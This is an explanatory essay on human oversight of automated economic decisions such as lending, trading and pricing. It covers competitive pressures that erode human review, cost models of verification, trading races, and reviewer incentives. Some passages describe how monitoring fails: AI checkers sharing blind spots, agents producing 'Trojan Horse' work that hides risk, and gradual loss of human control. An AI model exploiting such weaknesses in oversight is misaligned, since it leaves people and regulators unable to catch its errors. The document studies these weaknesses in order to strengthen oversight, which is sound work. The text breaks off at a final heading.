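# Human oversight of automated economic processes under competitive pressure

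## What it takes to oversee an automated economic process

Human oversight of automated economic processes means people supervising software that trades, sets prices, grants credit or manages workers. Firms automate these decisions because software makes them faster and more cheaply than employees do. Oversight is meant to catch the decisions that software gets wrong and to keep someone answerable for all of them. But a firm that pays for careful checking may lose profit, customers or investment to a rival that has dropped it. This competitive pressure affects how much oversight a firm will pay for.

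An automated economic process is a recurring economic decision that software makes or largely determines. For example, when a pension fund wants to sell half a million shares, a trading program splits the order into small lots and chooses the time and price for each. An online shop's software checks competitors' prices every hour and adjusts the shop's own. A bank's model scores a loan application and rejects it. A delivery platform's software classifies a series of cancelled jobs as fraud and closes the courier's account, which ends the courier's work there.

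"Largely determines" covers the many cases where an employee signs the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is HART, a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending for the police in Durham, England. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS also cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that rates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure may only mean that the tool is usually right, but where staff rely that heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS would have the organisation treat the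 system as though it ran on its own.

### In, on and over the loop

A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, as when a platform closes an account only after an employee agrees. A person on the loop watches the process run and steps in when needed, like a trader who monitors a program's orders and can stop them. A person over the loop sets the goals and reviews overall results, like a pricing manager who sets a minimum margin and reads a weekly summary but never sees most of the individual prices.

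The speed of a process partly determines how people can oversee it. A trading program can send and cancel an order in less time than a person needs to read it, so nobody can approve its orders one by one, whereas a dismissal can wait a day. Where speed doesn't decide the matter, regulators differ on how closely people should be involved. Alain Otaegui of the European Banking Authority accepts a high degree of automation in banks' identity and fraud checks but wants them to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). Executives of the Bank of England and of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider human checks on single outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop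 as AI governance tool*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, which is close to oversight over the loop. The weakness of this approach is that overall results can look healthy while the software treats a small group of customers badly.

Firms do not always use these terms carefully. Prove AI, which builds software for auditing AI, describes four arrangements that are all called "human in the loop" in banks' checks for money laundering, where software raises an alert and a person must decide what to do about it. An analyst may approve the handling of every alert, see only the alerts above some threshold of risk or doubt, review a sample afterwards, or sign off on a summary of the whole batch at the end of the month. Only approval of every alert puts a person in the loop in the strict sense. Prove AI suggests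 that firms state a coverage ratio, meaning the share of items that a person actually reviewed. This is one vendor's proposal, not a standard, and the company does not say how many banks use each arrangement. The ratio is still useful because it can show a decline in human review even when the policy has not changed. For example, if someone raises the threshold, fewer alerts reach the analyst, but the bank's description of its controls stays the same.

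### Five conditions for meaningful oversight

Oversight is meaningful when the people who carry it out have the information, time, competence, authority and incentive to change the outcome. Nominal oversight exists on paper but rarely can or does change the outcome. A person's place in the process does not show which kind of oversight they provide. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns public agencies that productivity targets and lack of time can make meaningful oversight nominal even when a human reviewer remains in place.

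These conditions overlap with a more abstract list from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They say time pressure can undermine causal power and epistemic access, and they leave competence out of the definition because a competent person is more likely to meet the four conditions. In a business, time and competence should each be a separate condition, because a manager pays for hours and skill and can cut either without changing anything else.

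For example, a bank employee might review loan applications that software has refused. The software turned down a baker because it treated a one-off tax bill as a sign of financial distress. The bakery is sound, and a careful reviewer with the accounts open would see that. What happens if the bank removes just one of the five conditions?

Without information, the reviewer sees a score and the word "refuse" but not the applicant's accounts. Skill and goodwill don't help, because nothing on the screen distinguishes the baker from an applicant who really is in trouble. An explanation from the software may not help either. The EDPS points out that such explanations tend to clarify routine decisions but may leave unusual cases, which the model handles poorly, looking as straightforward as the rest.

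Time is the easiest condition to quantify. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loan decisions a day and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours, a day's work for 125 people on eight-hour shifts. Five reviewers would have 40 hours between them, or 14.4 seconds per decision. That is enough time to confirm that a file exists and that the software has given some reason, but not to read a set of accounts.

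The five reviewers could instead spend the full six minutes on each of 400 cases, a coverage ratio of 4%. If the software errs once in a hundred decisions, it makes 100 mistakes that day, and a random sample of 400 cases will contain about four of them. Reviewing the riskiest cases should catch more, provided that the software's estimate of risk is reliable in the cases it gets wrong. The EDPS accepts sampling where volumes are high, and would raise the rate for risky or uncertain decisions. It also notes that reviewers find mistakes after the harm is done, and that people outside the sample get no check at all.

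A reviewer who lacks competence has the accounts and the six minutes but cannot read a small firm's books, or does not know that the model handles irregular income badly. A similar problem arose in the Basque Country, where police and later judges used a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, many of them lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed its recommendations without examining them.

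A reviewer lacks authority if they can spot a mistake but do no more than add a comment to the file. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In Polish job centres, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories of support from 2014 to 2019. Advisers had the formal right to correct it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade corrections. The advisers were also overloaded and poorly trained, so several conditions for oversight failed together, which is probably the more common pattern. Lack of choice may also affect the overseer's outlook. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and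 less connected to the resulting drone crash.

The last requirement is an incentive to intervene. The reviewer could overturn the decision on the baker's loan, but the bank counts closed files and demands a written justification for every reversal. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after overruling a system may let a bad output stand. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is the closest to a pure case of bad incentives. Software compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices where the two disagreed. By the EDPS's account, staff had the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice, at least in theory. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed notices on without proper review, which caused widespread injustice.

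A bank cannot make up for one missing condition by adding more of another. Doubling the review time does not help a reviewer who is not allowed to change the result. Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Even a reviewer who has all five may grow less watchful when errors are rare, which the EDPS calls well documented.

### Tracking and tracing

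The five conditions concern the reviewer. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what must be true of the machine and people together for the whole arrangement to count as controlled. They wrote about weapons and self-driving cars, and drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which holds that people control an action when it comes from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. They turn these two requirements into two necessary conditions for systems, both of which apply to economic software with little adjustment.

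The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Whether it does depends on what it would have done in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A credit model can go wrong in the same way. If it refuses people because of their postcode, and most people in that postcode do struggle to repay, its record will look good. But the bank's reason for refusing a loan is that the applicant cannot repay it, and the model would also refuse applicants in that postcode who could repay.

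The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if these two kinds of understanding are split between people. Suppose a software vendor's engineers know that their credit model misjudges the self-employed, but regard lending as the bank's responsibility. The bank's credit officer accepts responsibility for lending but believes the model is sound. Each has only one kind of understanding, and no one is in a position to prevent the bank from refusing the baker a loan.

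Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision, so a process can satisfy both with someone over the loop. Putting someone in the loop can still fail both conditions if that person just presses a button when a light comes on. People can also gain control by changing the surroundings in which a process operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot cope safely with cyclists. Similarly, a bank could avoid using a model on self-employed people if it cannot assess them.

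The account deliberately leaves open whose reasons a system must respond to. On this view, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are. By the same logic, a pricing program that pursues its owner's profit under a manager who fully understands it passes both tests, whatever it does to customers. Economic processes often give owners this kind of control without protecting everyone else.

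### Who does the overseeing

An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who makes it. Suppose reviewing a refused loan costs a bank €3 and, on average, saves the bank €1 in lost business and applicants €5 in harm. The review is worth twice its cost, but a bank that counts only its own money will not do it.

In financial markets, such costs often spread through a loss of liquidity, the ease with which a holder can sell an asset quickly without moving its price much. When many buyers are bidding near the current price, the pension fund can sell its half million shares with little effect on the price. If those buyers have withdrawn, the same order drives the price down, and everyone else who has to sell that afternoon gets less. One firm's faulty program can drain a market's liquidity in this way, and the firm bears only its own share of the losses.

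For this reason, it matters where oversight sits. People inside the firm know the software best and can alter it directly. The Financial Stability Board (2026) has issued a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for the use of AI, which it urges boards and senior managers of financial institutions to refer to. Human oversight is one of the topics, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). But the firm also bears the €3. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 628 financial firms, AI vendors and public authorities, found that 55% of the firms named loss of human oversight as a top risk, against 42% of the authorities. The survey item also included losing the ability to do the work by hand. Yet only 18% of firms thought that the regulated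 institution should bear primary responsibility for harm from AI, compared with 38% of authorities. Firms most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case.

The operator of a market, such as a stock exchange or an online marketplace, can also provide oversight. It sees all participants' orders, while each firm sees mainly its own, and it can pause trading or exclude a participant. But it usually earns fees on trading volume, so a pause costs it money too. This second layer of oversight is missing on a delivery platform, where the company that closes a courier's account also runs the market in which the courier finds work.

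The state, through regulators, legislatures and courts, can bind all competitors at once and take account of costs that fall on outsiders. But it often lacks information, the first of the five conditions. In the Cambridge survey, only 24% of responding authorities collected data on AI adoption among the firms they supervised, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Only 5% tracked whether AI was causing markets to move together, a danger that a single firm cannot easily detect from the inside.

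## Why competition rewards firms that remove human checks

Suppose two banks compete to lend to small businesses, and each has employees who review the applications its software rejects. In this example, which uses invented figures, each bank earns €10 million a year while both keep the review. If only one drops it, that bank saves on salaries, answers applicants faster and takes customers from its rival, so it earns €13 million and the rival earns €4 million. If both drop it, neither has an advantage. Competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, but they still lose money on bad decisions, so each earns €6 million.

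| | Bank B keeps review | Bank B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A keeps review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| **Bank A drops review** | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Bank A earns more by dropping its review, whatever Bank B does. If B keeps its review, A earns 13 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If B drops its review, A earns 6 by dropping and 4 by keeping. B's manager can reason in the same way, so both banks drop their reviews and earn 6, although both would have preferred the 10 they would have earned by keeping them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both managers understand exactly what the review is worth.

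Suppose a regulator fines any bank 3 for dropping its review. A bank that drops the review while its rival keeps it then earns 10, the same as if it had kept it. If its rival has also dropped the review, the bank earns 3, less than the 4 it would earn by keeping it. A bank with a careful rival neither gains nor loses by dropping the review, so in practice the fine should be slightly higher than 3. It should also be higher if the regulator may miss offenders. If the regulator catches only one in four, the fine has to be 12 to have the same expected cost. With a large enough fine, both banks keep the review, neither pays the fine, and both earn more than they would without the rule, so the banks themselves may want it.

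The banks would not want it if both earned 11 after dropping the review. They would then have no dilemma, and the applicants whom the software wrongly refused would bear the loss. The table does not show that loss because its payoffs include only the banks' money.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Firms can become more tempted to drop a human check over time, even if their managers and rules stay the same. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) explains this with a model of two costs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The paper focuses mainly on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal without approval of each step.

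The cost to automate a task depends on the task's difficulty and falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what a firm pays a competent person to check whether the result is right. In the model, it equals the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer finds out within milliseconds that a piece of code won't compile, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because the person who approved the result remains responsible for it in the meantime. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often anticipate the outcome, but experts also charge more. An expert who works twice as fast as a colleague for three times the wage costs 50% more per check.

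A firm automates a task when software does it for less than a person's wage. It has a person check the result when checking costs less than the most the firm is willing to pay for it. Suppose 40% of tasks are worth automating and 50% are affordable to check. In the simplest version of Catalini and colleagues' model, doubling effective computing power raises the share worth automating to 80%. The share affordable to check stays at 50%, because the formula for verification doesn't include computing power. At least 30% of all tasks are now worth automating but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two shares the measurability gap.

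The two costs divide work into four zones. The "safe industrial zone" contains tasks that are cheap to automate and cheap to check. Matching invoices to payments probably belongs here, since checking a match only requires comparing the totals. The "runaway risk zone" contains tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, such as predicting which small firms will still be solvent in five years. The "human artisan zone" contains tasks that a person still does more cheaply than a machine and that are easy to check, such as repairing the baker's oven. The "pure tacit zone" contains tasks that are expensive both to automate and to check, perhaps negotiating a merger. As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the artisan zone to the safe zone, and from the tacit zone to the runaway risk zone.

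In the model, a firm may automate tasks in the runaway risk zone without a check, rather than leave them to people, because it ignores harm to others. It chooses the checking budget that minimizes the sum of what it spends on checking and what it expects to lose from unchecked failures. It therefore spends more on checking until the last euro saves just one euro of its own losses. The €3 loan review from the earlier example prevents €6 of total harm, so it would pay for itself only if the bank had to bear at least half of that harm. If the bank bears almost none of it, the bank will choose to pay for almost no checking. Liability, compulsory insurance and damage to a firm's reputation all raise the share of harm that the firm bears.

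The amount the firm should spend on human review also falls when its software improves, because each unchecked decision then does less damage on average. A manager who cuts the review team after a good year may be acting sensibly, but the firm needs reviewers to find out whether the software has improved.

Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting externality by multiplying the volume of automated work by the share that nobody reliably checks and by the degree to which the software departs from what people wanted. For example, if a bank's software makes a million decisions, 40% of them go unchecked and 5% of those are wrong, 20,000 bad decisions get through. They call this a "Trojan Horse" externality because bad work looks like good work until its consequences appear, as when a hedge fund run by AI agents earns steady returns by taking a hidden risk of ruin. Even without this harm, firms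 would check too little, because a firm that works out how to catch a certain kind of error pays the full cost, while its rivals can learn from the result.

Firms could use AI to check AI, which would get cheaper as computing does. Every decision could then be checked, but the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong. If the checker misses a tenth of these errors, 0.5% of all decisions are undetected mistakes. If it was trained on data similar to the system's and misses four-fifths of them, the figure is 4%. In both cases, the firm's records would show that every decision had been checked.

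The model's pessimistic result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that human checking does not get much cheaper as computing improves. This is doubtful for some work. Catalini and colleagues themselves point out that people can check a mathematical proof without understanding how the software found it, and that better tools for inspecting AI agents would make experts faster. The gap widens only if such tools improve more slowly than automation does. Where AI does the checking, the result depends on how often it fails together with the system it checks, and the model simply assumes that this effect is large. The core version also takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing as given, and assumes that people gain the experience needed for checking from routine work, which automation takes away.

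The model also assumes that only verified work by agents adds to useful output, which makes unchecked automation look worse than it often is. A shop's pricing software, for example, can set thousands of sensible prices that nobody looks at. The model explains well why a firm might check too little, but it does not estimate how much checking firms have given up or the resulting damage.

### Does strict oversight make a firm uncompetitive?

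*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage to rivals that hand over substantial control to AI, and might become unable to compete at all. This is part of a larger argument that the economy mostly produces what people want because it depends on them as workers and customers. Around 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, people lose the wages that give them influence as customers, as well as the option of going on strike.

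Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives for firms to replace human checks with AI. The first is competitive pressure, because AI may make better and faster decisions about investment, supplies and the use of resources. The second is scale. A bank needs years to train another credit officer but can copy its software for the price of the computing. The third is gaps in regulation. An employer has to observe minimum wages and pay social security contributions for a human reviewer, but owes few such costs for a program. The fourth is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers invest less in skills that they expect AI to replace. This shrinks the supply of skilled people before the software is ready, which makes it more likely that AI will replace them.

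In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the same pressure on firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions, and add that handing decisions to AI would be hard to reverse. Once software sets the pace at some firms, others need more software to keep up. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive. This is a plausible account of how a series of sensible decisions could lead to an outcome nobody chose. But like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue from incentives and do not measure what happens to firms that keep human checks.

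How much a firm gains by removing a human check depends partly on what the check costs relative to the decision it protects. If a reviewer costs a bank €40 an hour, a six-minute review costs €4. On a loan of €20,000, that is 0.02% of the amount, and a rival is unlikely to win many customers by saving it. For an online shop reviewing a €40 refund, the same €4 is a tenth of the sum at stake, and a shop that reviewed every refund could well lose out to one that didn't. A firm may therefore be able to afford strict oversight of one process but not of another.

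Human checks also cause delay, which can matter much more than wages. A business owner may accept an extra day's wait for a loan, but in some financial markets the first firm to act on an opportunity takes the whole profit.

### Trading races on the London Stock Exchange

When the price of a share index rises in Chicago, some offers to sell related shares in London become too cheap. The firms that posted these offers try to cancel them, while other firms try to buy first. Even if all of them see the news at the same moment, the exchange processes messages one at a time, so one firm wins and the others get nothing. Profiting from outdated prices in this way is called latency arbitrage.

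Ordinary market data do not show these races because they omit the orders that came too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The UK's financial regulator had obtained this record from the exchange. It contained around 2.2 billion messages, covering the shares of the 350 largest companies on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The researchers counted a race when two or more participants tried to trade or cancel in the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

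"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found 537 races a day between trading firms, or about one a minute, for the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. Coincidence can't explain this, because if messages arrived at random, two that could belong to a race would fall within half a millisecond of each other only about four times a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes roughly 200,000 microseconds to react to a signal, so a firm that had a trader approve each order would never win. Even a firm whose own risk software added just 10 microseconds to each order would lose many of the races it now wins.

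The races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, and six firms won 82% of them. An average race was worth about £2. The winners' profit comes from firms that post prices at which others can trade. These firms lose a little whenever a faster firm trades at an outdated price, and they make up for it by offering everyone slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues put this cost at 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading volume, or 0.53 basis points (£53 on a trade of £1 million) if it is spread only over trades outside the races. They estimate that eliminating the races, for example by processing orders in batches, would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%.

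That comes to about £60 million a year in the UK. For stock markets worldwide, the researchers estimate around $5 billion, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race may last. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange. The researchers think ordinary households saving for retirement needn't worry about the cost, though it matters to large investors.

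For this kind of trading, Kulveit and colleagues are right that a firm can't compete in the races if a person has to approve each trade. People can still oversee a program by setting its limits in advance, watching it and stopping it. Slower participants also stayed in the market. Those outside the top six firms provided 58% of the liquidity that others took in races, although they often lost money on it. The study measures the cost of the race for speed, but not how many errors a human check would have caught or what those errors cost.

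### When care pays

A firm gains from removing people only if its software does well enough without them. General-purpose AI models have yet to do so reliably in trading. According to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, the startup Nof1 gave eight leading models $10,000 each in four contests and let them trade US technology stocks for two weeks. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same instructions, one model made 158 trades and another 1,418. A blog that followed 11 such contests found that the typical model made money in only two.

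These contests are short and far from rigorous, and newer models may do better. They had no comparison group with human supervision, so they don't show how much a human check would have helped. Bloomberg reports that some firms still keep "human in the loop" as their motto for trading real money, and the contest results suggest that these firms aren't necessarily sacrificing profit.

Customers may also prefer a careful firm. In the game with the two banks, suppose a bank that drops its review loses enough customers that it earns 9 instead of 13. If its rival keeps its review, a bank now does better by keeping its own, which earns it 10. But if both banks have already dropped the review, neither will bring it back alone, because it would earn 4 instead of 6. The market can therefore stay in either state, depending on where it starts. If both banks have dropped the review, one will restore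 it first only if doing so earns it more than 6. Insurers could help by charging that bank lower premiums, and lenders by charging it lower interest, if they expect it to have fewer expensive failures.

Catalini and colleagues think rewards for verifying work could become important. They expect buyers to pay more for work whose origin they can verify, and AI companies to compete by guaranteeing results and compensating customers when something goes wrong. They expect firms to pay for expert checks mainly where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, defence and parts of finance.

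All of this works only if outsiders can tell careful firms from careless ones. A baker who applies for a loan can't see whether the bank's reviewer spends six minutes on a file or 14 seconds. If customers can't tell, they won't pay more, and the careful bank pays for its reviews without earning anything extra. Insurers have a similar problem when they lack good records of past failures. Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the damage that the most capable systems could do across the economy.

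In November 2026, St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in this being true. They were also talking about AI agents that would choose and carry out their own strategies, rather than the narrow programs that compete on speed in London, which have long traded without approval of each order.

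The Observer commentary *The Personality Problem at the Heart of A.I. Trading* (April 2026) is less cautious. It reports that over the previous year, major exchanges and trading platforms had begun to introduce agents that carry out multi-step strategies without continuous human prompts. It calls autonomy a "structural imperative" in markets such as cryptocurrency, where opportunities last milliseconds. The two accounts are compatible because a platform can offer such agents long before large investors trust them with much money, and a need for speed does not make an agent's strategy profitable.

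Surveys show that firms are adopting agents quickly, but mostly for work other than trading. Reuters (2026) reports that 52% of the financial-sector respondents to the Cambridge survey were already using agents in some form, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Financial firms use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, where mistakes are usually smaller and easier to correct than a bad trade.

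Firms counted as adopters in the survey may still have people checking. In its draft practices, the Financial Stability Board suggests human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain amount, and a bank that follows this advice would still count as an adopter. The 52% figure therefore doesn't show how many firms have dropped a check. Many firms in the same survey feared losing human oversight, but that doesn't show whether they have dropped checks either. Managers caught in a prisoner's dilemma might report this fear because they would rather everyone kept their checks, but so might managers who are worried enough to keep theirs whatever their rivals do.

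### Competition between countries

A rule that binds both banks ends the game between them, but the regulators who make such rules can face a similar one. If one country requires human review and its neighbour does not, some firms may move their business to the neighbour. The stricter country then loses jobs and tax revenue. It may not even be safer, because a market crash in the neighbouring country can spread to it. A regulator who believes a rule is justified may therefore decide not to be the first to introduce it.

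Catalini and colleagues model this as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows the growth of capability, so both cut safety to the minimum. This result is less informative than it looks, because the formula for security leaves out the harm from accidents. A country in this model would cut safety even if it didn't care about its rival, since safety work only slows it down. A more realistic version would subtract the harm a country expects to suffer from its own AI systems. How much safety it chose would then depend on how much of the harm fell within its borders, just as a bank's budget for checking depends on its share of the losses.

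Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most extreme case, a race between great powers to build AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They warn that officials who find it unacceptable to fall behind might tolerate a risk of losing control of more than 10%. They compare this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Rivalry over loan reviews or trading rules has much lower stakes, and a bank regulator has less reason to see a small lag as a disaster.

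For ordinary economic processes, regulators have more reason to fear being stricter than their neighbours when the activity can move abroad more easily. A trading firm can send its orders to an exchange in another country. A delivery platform can't take its couriers in Lyon to a country with looser rules on dismissal, and its foreign competitors in Lyon have to follow the same rules.

Countries with large markets can reduce the problem by applying their rules to anyone who sells there. Catalini and colleagues propose that democracies do this together and admit only foreign AI services that provably meet safety standards. They also think strict countries could attract business by being trustworthy. International standards would also help if regulators could rely on each other to apply them. The Financial Stability Board's draft practices are non-binding, so a country that adopted them in full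 could not be sure its competitors would do the same.

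## Why the people assigned to check stop checking

A bank that keeps its loan reviewers, whether out of caution or because the law requires a human decision, still has to get them to review. It can count the files they close but can't see how carefully they read them. When the software is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything has almost the same record as one who examines every file.

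The more reliable an AI system becomes, the more an employer has to pay people to keep looking for its mistakes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational manager may put off adopting a better system, or run it unchecked and accept occasional failures. According to a summary of their research by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the manager may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers alert.

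### What attention costs

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes the argument. The AI gets a task wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 (accepting whatever the AI produced) and 1 (full attention). The reviewer finds and corrects a mistake with probability q(e), which rises with effort, with diminishing returns, and reaches 1 at full effort. Reviewing also takes time and is tiring, and c(e) measures this burden. Each further bit of effort adds at least as much to the burden as the last, and usually more. The final output is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it, so its accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

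In the simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, a reviewer who earns a reward R for each correct output can expect a net gain of R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2 per file. A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate pR and the cost at the rate e, so the reviewer chooses e = pR. To hold effort at 0.5, where the reviewer catches half of the AI's mistakes, the employer has to pay R = 0.5/p.

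| AI error rate p | Reward R per correct output | AI mistakes per 1,000 files | Mistakes corrected | Pay per corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

Effort costs the reviewer 0.125 per file in every row. Nearly all the pay is for outputs that would have been correct anyway. When the AI becomes ten times more accurate, the employer pays ten times as much per file and the reviewer finds a tenth as many mistakes, so each corrected mistake costs about a hundred times as much.

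Yin and colleagues prove that no linear scheme of this kind avoids the problem. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment must be at least some constant divided by p. This includes random spot checks, where the employer rewards only the files it audits. They also derive a weaker bound for any scheme based on accuracy alone, including bonuses for overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers. Under these schemes, the payment must grow at least in line with log(1/p), so each tenfold improvement in the AI adds a fixed amount to the minimum payment instead of multiplying it. The minimum still has no upper limit, and it grows faster if the reviewer dislikes risk.

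The proof of the logarithmic bound requires a single pay rule that works at every error rate, so the bound does not cover an employer who knows the current rate and writes a rule to suit it. In the example with p = 0.001, a bonus of about 824 for each mistake-free batch of 1,000 files would also hold effort at 0.5, and would cost the employer about 0.5 per file instead of 500. But the employer would have to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right, and a reviewer working at that effort would still lose the bonus in about 39% of batches.

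Both bounds also assume that pay can't be negative. A fine of 500 for each wrong output would give the reviewer the same incentive as a reward of 500 for each correct one, and cost the reviewer only 0.25 per file on average. Few employers can impose a fine 4,000 times the effort a file requires. The threat of dismissal works similarly, but only if the employer is likely to discover the mistake.

Checking less is sometimes the right decision. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long people should spend looking for errors if they consider the full consequences of missing one. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error when there is one and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed error causes ten hours of work later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, a well-informed reviewer responds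 to a better AI by checking less, so the work gets faster but errors get through at the same rate as before.

The reviewer has to know the error rate, though. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does may save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed errors are counted. Someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold.

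A manager may get little warning before a reviewer stops checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and not check. A slight difference in a worker's ability to spot errors, or a slight improvement in the AI, can change which option the worker chooses. The workers in the model have no psychological bias, and they stop checking because they no longer gain from it, even where their employer still would.

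### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose rewarding reviewers for finding mistakes that the employer has planted. The employer mixes these "sentinel tasks" at random into the ordinary work. The AI's output in each one is known to be wrong, so a reviewer who copies it fails. Many data-labelling platforms already test workers on items with known answers, but a worker can pass by copying the AI if it gets those items right.

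In the simple case above, effort now equals the share of sentinel tasks multiplied by the bonus for correcting one. If 5% of files contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, whatever the AI's own error rate. Out of 1,000 files, 50 are sentinel tasks. The reviewer corrects 25 of them and earns 250, or 0.25 per file, plus any fixed wage. The employer also pays to prepare the planted errors.

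Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors. Their effort on an ordinary file then depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel task. If they put the chance at 4% instead of 5%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the employer can restore it with a bonus of 12.5. If they can tell at a glance which files contain a planted error, they have no reason to examine the others. The employer's tests would then show excellent results while reviewers missed real mistakes.

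The AI's real past mistakes are the hardest to recognise, but the employer needs a stock of them. Invented errors are easier to produce in large numbers but more likely to look odd. In a figure such as a borrower's income, a careful reviewer might accept a small error, while a large one is obvious. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing real and invented errors, and point out that an odd-looking error can still serve its purpose if the reviewer has to read the whole file to find it.

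In their model, a reviewer never changes a correct output, but a real reviewer might. If a bank planted only wrongful refusals, a reviewer who approved every refused applicant would collect every bonus without reading a file. So the bank would also have to include refusals it knows are sound, and deduct something when the reviewer overturns one.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data. It reached a given statistical precision for roughly 70% to 80% less money than the other methods. It kept its lead when the simulated reviewers cared only a quarter to three-quarters as much about the bonus as the employer had assumed. But because these reviewers responded to bonuses according to a formula, the results don't show how a bored loan officer would respond.

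### What reviewers do in experiments

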